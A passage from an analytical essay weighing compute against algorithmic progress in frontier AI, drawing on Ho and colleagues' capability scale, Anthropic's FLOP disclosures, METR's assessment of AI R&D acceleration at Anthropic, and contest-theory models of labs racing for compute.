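The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because the scores of models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other.

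On the resulting scale, the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scores track METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. Ho and colleagues did not use release dates or training compute to build the scale, so any relationship they later find between capability and compute does not result from how the scale was built.

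A single number hides differences between models. Several Claude models, for example, do better on a programming benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on one that tests recognizing places in photographs. The scale also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, which lean toward mathematics and reasoning and which developers can train for.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

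To separate compute from algorithms, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises by the same amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor:

C = k × ln F + b

*F* is the training compute in FLOP, *k* is the gain in capability when compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then subtracted k × ln F from the capability of each frontier model to get *b*, which rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore:

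exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If reaching some level of capability takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year, it should take about 10²⁵ next year.

The answer depends heavily on which Llama generation supplies *k*:

| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

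A lower *k* means extra compute adds less, so better algorithms have to explain more of the progress. Across all three generations, the plausible range runs from no saving to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least but found no good reason to leave it out.

Epoch AI's index scores for the Llama 3.1 models show why *k* is hard to estimate. The small, middle and large versions score about 115, 125 and 129. Each doubling of compute added about 3.2 points between the small and middle versions but only about 1.4 between the middle and large ones, a flattening like the one in Whitfill's test. The scores are uncertain by several points, so some of the drop may be noise. But if returns do diminish like this, a slope measured on small models overstates the effect of extra compute on large ones.

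An earlier study by Ho and others (2024) found a threefold saving each year. It covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. The sixfold figure also counts post-training, which includes most of the methods behind reasoning models, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that progress doubled in speed.

Estimates are much higher for *catch-up*, which is how much less compute a later developer needs to match a capability that someone else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year by the median of these lines, and about 60-fold by a weighted average.

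One reader argued that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which made later models look efficient. The author removed both and still found annual compute savings of 44-fold on average and 16-fold at the median, so the objection was mostly wrong. The estimated savings still vary widely between lines, from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The sample also leaves out many of the leading labs' models, because nobody outside the labs has good compute estimates for them. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

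Even if the 60-fold estimate is right, it measures catch-up, not the buildout's effect on the frontier. A follower can train on the answers of a stronger model, which somebody had to spend compute to build. Fast catch-up shows that others can reproduce a capability with little compute once a leading lab has reached it, but it doesn't show that the lab could have got there first with so little.

### Splitting a year's progress

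Suppose the compute behind the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves sixfold. (Ho and colleagues' numbers imply that compute grew about 4.5-fold.) Together, the two are worth a 30-fold increase in compute with unchanged methods. Since capability depends on the logarithm of compute, the split uses logarithms too:

ln 5 = 1.61 and ln 6 = 1.79, for a total of 3.40

Training compute gets 1.61 ÷ 3.40, or about 47%, and algorithms get 53%. Other estimates of the yearly saving give quite different splits, still with fivefold growth in compute:

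| Yearly saving from algorithms | Share of training compute | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| none (low end of the range) | 100% | 0% |
| 3-fold (earlier study) | 59% | 41% |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 47% | 53% |
| 20-fold (using Llama 3.1) | 35% | 65% |
| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 29% | 71% |

The estimate of *k* is still the weakest part of the calculation. One unit on the original scale is about 24 points on the current index, so Ho and colleagues' average *k* equals about 4 points for each factor of *e* in training compute. Cunningham and his coauthors estimate 6.5 points. The index is rising 14 points a year, and by their estimate training compute would account for about three-quarters of that.

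Compute's share of progress also seems to change over time. The best score on the index rose 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If the score rises 4 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e*, fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 6.4 points a year. That would explain all of the progress in the earlier period and less than half of it since. Methods surely improved in 2023 and 2024 too, so either 4 points is too high or the compute behind the record-setting models grew less than fivefold a year. Either way, steady growth in training compute cannot explain why progress became more than twice as fast.

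Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines this change on four measures and finds that progress sped up on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. It finds no speedup on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. There is little WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a speedup could have gone unnoticed.

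The researchers cannot separate the causes, since labs started using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months. The split counts only training compute, so the 53% attributed to algorithms includes gains from inference compute, which lets a model work longer on each question. AISI's tests with larger token budgets suggest these gains could be large.

### Why the shares are not causal

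The more serious problem is treating the 53% credited to algorithms as progress that would have happened without the new data centers, since labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If half of algorithmic progress depended on growth in experimental compute, then training and experimental compute together would account for about 73% of total progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that all algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute, which would raise compute's share to 100%.

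*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithms, and lists compute for experiments as one of the inputs to algorithmic progress. The buildout could therefore have a large effect even if algorithms account for most of the progress. To estimate that effect, we would need to know how much worse the algorithms would be if the labs had run fewer experiments, which we can't learn from a split of past progress.

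The split also credits algorithms with gains that appear only at large scale. Gundlach and his coauthors argued in 2025 that two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for most of the measured gains in training efficiency. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that builds on this work, gives an example. Suppose transformers were twice as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 20 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers had adopted transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger ones, researchers using the usual method would still find a tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025.

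The essay's author, who is not a specialist in training models, estimates that apart from these two changes, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018. The small model nanochat supports the idea that progress is slower at a fixed scale. It matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay attributes a factor of about 6 in that 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100, over seven years, is a little less than a factor of 2 a year, and better training data probably accounts for the largest part of it.

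Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the problem is smaller for recent progress, because labs probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year before, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to change the result much. He uses an invented example to show how much of the gain depends on both compute and algorithms. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the total gain is tenfold. The new algorithms at the old scale would have given only a 2.5-fold gain, and the extra compute with the old algorithms would have given a threefold gain.

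Multiplying 2.5 by 3 gives 7.5, which leaves a factor of about 1.3 that the lab gets only by combining the extra compute with the new algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, compute alone accounts for 48% of the gain, algorithms alone for 40%, and the combination for the other 12%. The usual method attributes that 12% to algorithms, but the lab would not have had it without the extra chips. If labs published how their new methods perform at last year's scale, outsiders could do this calculation with real numbers.

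Treating all growth in training compute as an independent cause creates a bias in the other direction, overstating what the chips contributed. Some of that growth results from earlier algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce better products, which bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. OpenAI could hardly have rented 1.9 gigawatts of computers in 2025 if its models had stayed at the level of GPT-3.5.

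### Frontier models trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP

The strongest evidence against a large role for compute comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who can see the company's compute records. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. Outsiders had usually guessed higher.

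Machine Heart's Chinese-language *Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves* (2026) reports that Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, as AI makes research more productive. ITHome's Chinese-language *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, made the same disclosure and added that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

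The comparison with Grok 4 shows how large the savings can be. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scored 147 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025. Every 2026 Claude model in the index's data, which run to mid-August, scores at least 152. So whichever of them took less than 10²⁶ FLOP beat Grok 4 by at least 5 points with less than a fifth of the compute. Some of that difference is due to the companies rather than to progress between 2025 and 2026, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

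A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small compared with the buildout. If it lasts 90 days and gets 35% of an H100's peak speed, the number of chips required is:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 37,000

The run would have occupied about 3% of the estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents Anthropic had at the end of 2025, or between 2% and 4% using Epoch AI's full range for Anthropic's capacity. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $160 million to $240 million, under 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Many companies besides the hyperscalers could rent out 37,000 H100s. The fifth link in the argument is therefore weak for a run of this size, because Anthropic could have got the chips elsewhere.

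But Kaplan also wrote that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. Both can be true if most compute goes to experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning, which would fit the evidence that final runs take only about a tenth of research spending. A lab that uses 20 times as much compute in preparation as in the final run can produce a very efficient model, but the model's FLOP count will leave out most of the compute behind that efficiency. Kaplan's figures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that the buildout speeds up AI by making final runs bigger, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it does so by letting labs try more things.

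The disclosure is also limited because Anthropic gave no figure for any single model, and "most" could exclude the most important ones. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's wording would still be true if its largest models, Mythos and Fable, had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's data, Fable 5 is the only Claude model that set a record in 2026. If Fable 5 did exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the Claude models below that threshold advanced the frontier only by some other measure.

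Claude Opus 5, which Nesov thinks may have been under the line, still came within a point of Fable 5, a gap of less than a month of progress at the current pace. A smaller model can also learn from a larger one's outputs, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained the earlier Opus 4.8 this way. The FLOP count of the smaller model's training run would normally leave out the compute used to train the larger one. If Opus 5 needed Fable 5 to exist first, its low count is a poor measure of the compute needed to reach the frontier.

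Training runs may also soon get larger. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By the same calculation, such a run would need about 550,000 H100s for 90 days, or 46% of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. Few suppliers could provide that many connected chips at one site, so the hyperscalers' construction would matter much more than it does for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

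Anthropic also has a policy interest in the subject, but this is not a strong reason to doubt the figures. Some American laws use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for regulating a model, and since June the company has argued for lowering it to 10²⁵. The disclosure supports that argument. But the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and McCandlish says the disclosure also hurts the company competitively.

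### Pretraining loss and capability

Kaplan's post was a reply to OpenAI, which had published a different kind of evidence two weeks earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measures it on a fixed set of its own code, before any reinforcement learning. More pretraining compute reliably lowers the loss, so loss may seem like a good measure of how much the added compute has improved the models.

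OpenAI's own models show that a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. Anthropic gave capability scores for several of them on its internal version of the Epoch index, and Machine Heart lists these next to OpenAI's loss figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
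| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model with a clearly lower loss than o3. But o3 came out only seven weeks later and scored 9 to 12 points higher, which is eight to ten months of progress at the current rate. Compared with GPT-4o, o3 had almost the same loss but was trained with much more reinforcement learning. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.5.

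In this period, enlarging the pretraining run was a poor way to advance the frontier compared with training a similar base model differently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. That progress still depended on compute, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both use a lot of it. Neither company has published how much compute each model's reinforcement learning used, so outsiders can't tell how much of o3's lead came from a better method and how much from more compute at a later stage.

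Pretraining then started to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. It reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with a model that OpenAI had not released by November. At Anthropic, the loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, and then to 0.225 in November with an internal model. The last seven months brought almost as large a drop as the 14 months before them. (The two companies test on different text, so their loss figures cannot be compared with each other.)

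METR estimates that the improvement in OpenAI's loss accelerated by a factor of four to ten, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), but finds no acceleration of that size in the capability indexes. Problems with the loss figures may partly explain the difference. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz mentions that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons between older and newer models. The same drop in loss may also correspond to different gains in capability at different levels of loss.

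The timing of the faster fall in OpenAI's loss is consistent with the buildout causing it, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at the new Abilene site. More pretraining compute should first show up as a lower loss. But Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, and most of the models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so better methods or data must explain a good part of Anthropic's improvement. OpenAI has not published the training compute for any point on its curve, so its drop in loss could have come from a much larger run at Abilene or from better methods or data that it could have used in an older data center.

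## Evidence from inside the AI labs

Outsiders mostly have to guess how the labs divide their chips between experiments and training runs, but one outside group, METR, has studied Anthropic's internal records. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup comes from AI doing research work. Data centers therefore seem to explain little of the speedup, though they may explain more of Anthropic's overall progress, which METR wasn't studying. One critic argues that AI is getting credit for gains that also required extra chips.

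### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included the training compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the scores of unreleased models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

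The main measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR rounds this to "around twice" and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The finding applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit that Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits when it reports progress "around twice as quickly" as a year ago.

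The estimate also depends on which models METR includes. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.4 may be a better guide to the frontier as a whole, because a lab that is overtaking its rivals can speed up without advancing the best available model by as much.

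Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the usual pace before and after. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but nobody outside Anthropic can run benchmarks on those models.

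### What the 80% leaves out

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent", but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speedup began. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against Todd's suggestion that Anthropic got a temporary boost by putting an unusual amount of training compute into Mythos. It also fits Kaplan's disclosure that most of the company's 2026 models needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

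The 80% applies only to the added speed. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, or 38% of the current pace. Most of the other 62% is progress Anthropic would have made at its old speed, while its spending on compute grew about fourfold a year. METR's finding does not imply that the old speed would have continued if that growth had stopped. The buildout could therefore support a large part of today's progress even if it caused none of the recent acceleration.

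METR's finding about training compute also doesn't cover experiments. A lab could keep its training runs on trend and greatly increase its experiments, and the finding would still be correct.

### The case for crediting research compute

That gap is the subject of a reply from late November. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

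progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

*L* is research labor, whether human or AI, *R* is research compute, and "progress" is the rate at which methods improve. In this formula, the value of one more chip depends on the ratio of *L* to *R*. If AI triples *L*, each chip becomes more valuable. If chip prices stay the same, the lab should keep adding chips until *R* has also tripled, and progress then triples too. The extra labor multiplies progress by 1.83 and the extra compute multiplies it by 1.64, a split of 55 to 45 on a logarithmic scale.

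Applying this to METR's 80% gives AI 44 points and compute 36, leaving 20 for everything else. Tadepalli's post also tests the assumptions behind the split. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, lists those tests, and the main ones are easy to check with the formula.

The first assumption is that extra compute always costs the same. If the price of one more chip instead rises in proportion to R^e, the lab buys fewer chips, and AI's share of the joint effect becomes (0.55 + e) ÷ (1 + e). The table shows the effect of different price increases per doubling of research compute.

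| Price after each doubling | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's points out of 80 | Compute's points out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 55% | 44 | 36 |
| 30% higher | 67% | 54 | 26 |
| twice as high | 78% | 62 | 18 |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64 | 16 |

A constant price is hard to believe in 2026, when GPU rental prices were rising and Anthropic was paying extra for short-term compute. Taking chips away from customers also gives up revenue worth several times what the chips cost. This evidence doesn't measure how much Anthropic's own costs rise when it doubles its research compute, but it suggests that AI should get more than 44 points.

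On the other hand, researchers and chips may be harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's formula assumes. A lab with many new ideas would then need the extra chips almost regardless of price. In that case, according to Barlark, AI's share of the joint effect stays below 75% even if the chip price quadruples with each doubling, whereas the formula would give 85%.

The exponents could also be wrong. Labor's exponent would have to be about 0.9 for AI to keep nearly all the credit, which would make the split 72 to 8. Tadepalli thinks that is implausible because labs spend less on staff than on research compute, and a company that spends sensibly pays for each input roughly in proportion to its contribution. By that reasoning, labor's exponent should be below 0.55. Whitfill and his coauthors gave researchers about two-thirds of the weight in one version of their model, which would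 make the split 53 to 27. The exponents therefore change the split, but compute's part is not negligible under either estimate.

### Did Anthropic add the compute?

The most doubtful assumption is that a lab adjusts quickly. AI would get 80% of the joint effect only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because the company constantly thinks about how to allocate its chips. But a lab that is short of chips may be unable to adjust even if it wants to.

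The formula can be roughly checked against Anthropic's accounts. If AI made its researchers two or three times as productive, the formula implies that research compute should have risen to two or three times its previous trend. Anthropic's total compute spending grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, it was 4.3 times the level of a year earlier, and the share spent on research rose from about 60% to perhaps two-thirds, so research spending was only about a fifth above trend. By the formula, a fifth more compute accounts for about 12% of a doubling in progress, not 45%.

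This result favors METR, but the accounts measure research compute only roughly. They record dollars rather than chips, and prices were rising. More than half of the nine months' spending came in the third quarter, so research compute may have been well above trend by the time METR finished. Anthropic could also have moved chips from large training runs to experiments without changing its total research budget.

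*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) works backward from a doubling of overall progress to the increase in the effect of labor it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If methods are only one source of progress, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, and compute has not sped up, the effect of labor must be multiplied by the square of that, or about four to nine. Because later improvements are harder to find, Cotra guesses that the current figure is about tenfold. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold.

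If experimental compute had grown to match, a two- to threefold gain in labor would have been enough at the start. So the further the labor gain fell short of tenfold, the more extra compute is needed to explain METR's result. Kwa's estimate that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output is compatible with either a tenfold gain or a smaller one, because it is only a lower limit and leaves out help with other tasks.

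To judge the buildout's effect, the share of the speedup credited to compute matters less than how fast progress would have been without the extra chips. Suppose AI doubles research labor and the lab doubles its compute to match, making progress twice as fast. Without the extra compute, progress would have been only 1.46 times as fast, so more than half of the added speed would be lost, even though the logarithmic split credits compute with only 45% of the speedup. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the whole joint effect because the extra compute became worth buying only once AI could use it. That reasonably explains the timing of the speedup, but it would not mean that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup on its old chips.

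### Researchers on ideas and chips

Some of the researchers METR interviewed named compute as a limit. One, quoted by Barlark from the report, said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, and a third said AI let the team try many more experiments at once. These remarks fit Tadepalli's account. A researcher who might have had one experiment ready to run when code took weeks to write can now have ten, and each needs chips.

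The interviews don't show how much limited compute slows researchers down. Almost any researcher would like more chips, and a few sentences from about 15 people aren't enough to estimate how much faster they would work with twice as many. Kaplan, who can compare whole teams, said in December that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, but that statement doesn't measure the slowdown either.

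METR expects no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli suggests this is because Anthropic can buy more compute when it needs it. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations for the twelve months after September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, more than three times what it spent on compute in the previous twelve. METR's forecast would be evidence against the buildout's importance only if it also held for a lab that did not get the data centers it expected. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might have covered this case.

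Labs with much less compute offer a partial comparison. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and describes experiments as harder to run for developers with so much less compute. The two Chinese companies also differ from Anthropic in staff, revenue and access to chips, so their lag behind the frontier cannot be attributed to fewer experiments alone.

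### The missing allocation data

Better data on how labs divide their compute could settle much of this dispute. Anthropic has published a little, including an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute during one week of July 2026. If a lab divided new chips the same way, about 6 of every 100 chips added for research would go to safety. Some of the other 94 would serve purposes besides making models more capable, but the estimate is not evidence that extra capacity goes mainly to safety.

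Splitting compute between safety and everything else also doesn't address the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. To test Tadepalli's argument, outsiders would need to know how much compute Anthropic has used for experiments in each quarter since early 2024, separate from training runs. If compute for experiments grew much faster after October 2025, some of METR's 80 points should be attributed to chips. If it stayed on trend, METR's account would hold up well.

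METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway, before METR reached a conclusion, so no outside group has confirmed the 6% figure. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor key metrics like this one. It also expects its allocation to change if labs agree to slow down together.

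### Redactions and conflicts of interest

Readers have to take METR's 80% largely on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it said this information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since rivals would benefit from knowing which methods worked. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

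METR also depends on the company for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticizes redactions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's public statements have sometimes been more cautious than its private ones. In an August report, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup at just below 2x, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97x.

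The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of its earlier pace. Cotra explains that the doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Crediting more of the speedup to chips would therefore make it easier for Anthropic to argue that it is still below the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already passed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It may have the opposite incentive with investors, who may pay more for a company whose AI is already improving itself.

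Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence than METR's data. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR's previous research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained that a fourfold gain would mean AI assistance helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it. He thought that very unlikely. Counting lines of code avoids relying on self-assessment, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company's eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

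METR's result is somewhat more credible because it surprised people who were well placed to predict it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the assessment covers only one lab, whose 2026 models mostly came from fairly small training runs. OpenAI had more compute at the end of 2025 and trained GPT-6 Astra at the new Abilene site. METR has not published a comparable account of how much OpenAI's research gained from AI and how much from the chips.

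## Economic theory of selling compute to competing labs

Company accounts and METR's review show what the labs did with the chips they had. With fewer chips, their choices would have depended on their incentives, which economists study with models of rivals who spend money to win a prize. In these models, a seller that doesn't care who wins can still speed up the race by making compute cheaper for everyone. But if something else limits the total supply of compute, such as the output of memory factories, one seller's decision to build more or less may change very little.

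### A contest for one prize

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, such as spending money to win a monopoly from the government. Suppose *n* labs compete for a prize worth *V*, such as the profits of the market leader. Each lab buys *x* units of compute at a price of *c* per unit, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the compute the labs buy. If its rivals together have *R* units, its expected profit is:

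V × x ÷ (x + R) − c × x

The lab keeps buying until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected winnings:

V × R ÷ (x + R)² = c

Identical labs all buy the same amount, so R = (n − 1) × x. Solving for *x* and multiplying by *n* gives the total:

total compute = V × (n − 1) ÷ (n × c)

If the price falls by 20%, the total rises by 25%, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If the prize falls by half, the total also falls by half. If the number of labs goes from two to four, (n − 1) ÷ n rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the total rises by half.

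Adding labs raises total sales but may not improve the best AI model, because each lab buys less compute. With a prize of $200 billion, two labs would spend $50 billion each, while four would spend $37.5 billion each and get a quarter less compute. The lower price gives every lab 25% more compute. If the labs use the extra compute for research in the usual proportion, and their research compute grows fourfold a year, the model by Whitfill and his coauthors implies that each milestone arrives about two months earlier.

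The price cut doesn't change any lab's chance of winning, so a seller can treat all labs equally and still speed them all up. The labs' total spending doesn't change either, so a cloud company with no competitors would gain nothing by cutting its price, because it would have to build more for the same revenue. In this model, compute gets cheaper because sellers compete.

*V* includes only the profits that depend on being ahead. If every leading lab will keep a large business no matter which one has the best model, *V* is smaller and the labs race less.

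The model's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a more general version in which extra compute may improve a lab's chances less. The labs then buy less, but the percentage effects of price and entry stay the same. In both versions, the labs together never spend more than the prize is worth. Real labs might, since *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that contestants can overspend in this way if there are enough of them and they overrate their chances enough. The model also omits the revenue a lab earns from users during the race, which gives the lab a reason to buy compute even without a prize.

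### Racing with a shared risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that already have compute and choose how much of it to use for research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win, but any lab can cause a catastrophe that ruins all of them. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger.

Gan takes the basic scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three racing labs need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed a rule that maximized their combined value, this would take 69 months. The model isn't evidence that competition is this strong, because Gan chose the value of a head start to make racing labs put half of their compute into research.

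In the main version of Gan's model, two labs would put 11% of their compute into research, three would put 50%, and four would put 95%, the most the model allows. In Tullock's model, each lab buys less as rivals enter, but in Gan's, each lab keeps its own compute and shifts it toward research. This result depends on how the danger is assumed to grow with the number of labs. Under another plausible assumption, extra labs can lower the research share.

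*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more directly relevant to what a supplier does. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. Whether it also makes a disaster more likely depends on how many firms are racing.

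### Cheaper compute for one lab

A cloud company that invests in a lab may in effect give it a discount on compute. By Corchón's formulas for unequal contestants, if one of two labs pays 20% less per unit of compute, it buys 23% more, its rival buys 1% less, and the favored lab's chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%. The favored lab gets almost as much extra compute as it would from a general price cut, so favoritism can advance the frontier nearly as far. Among three labs, a lab gives up if its price is at least twice that of each rival.

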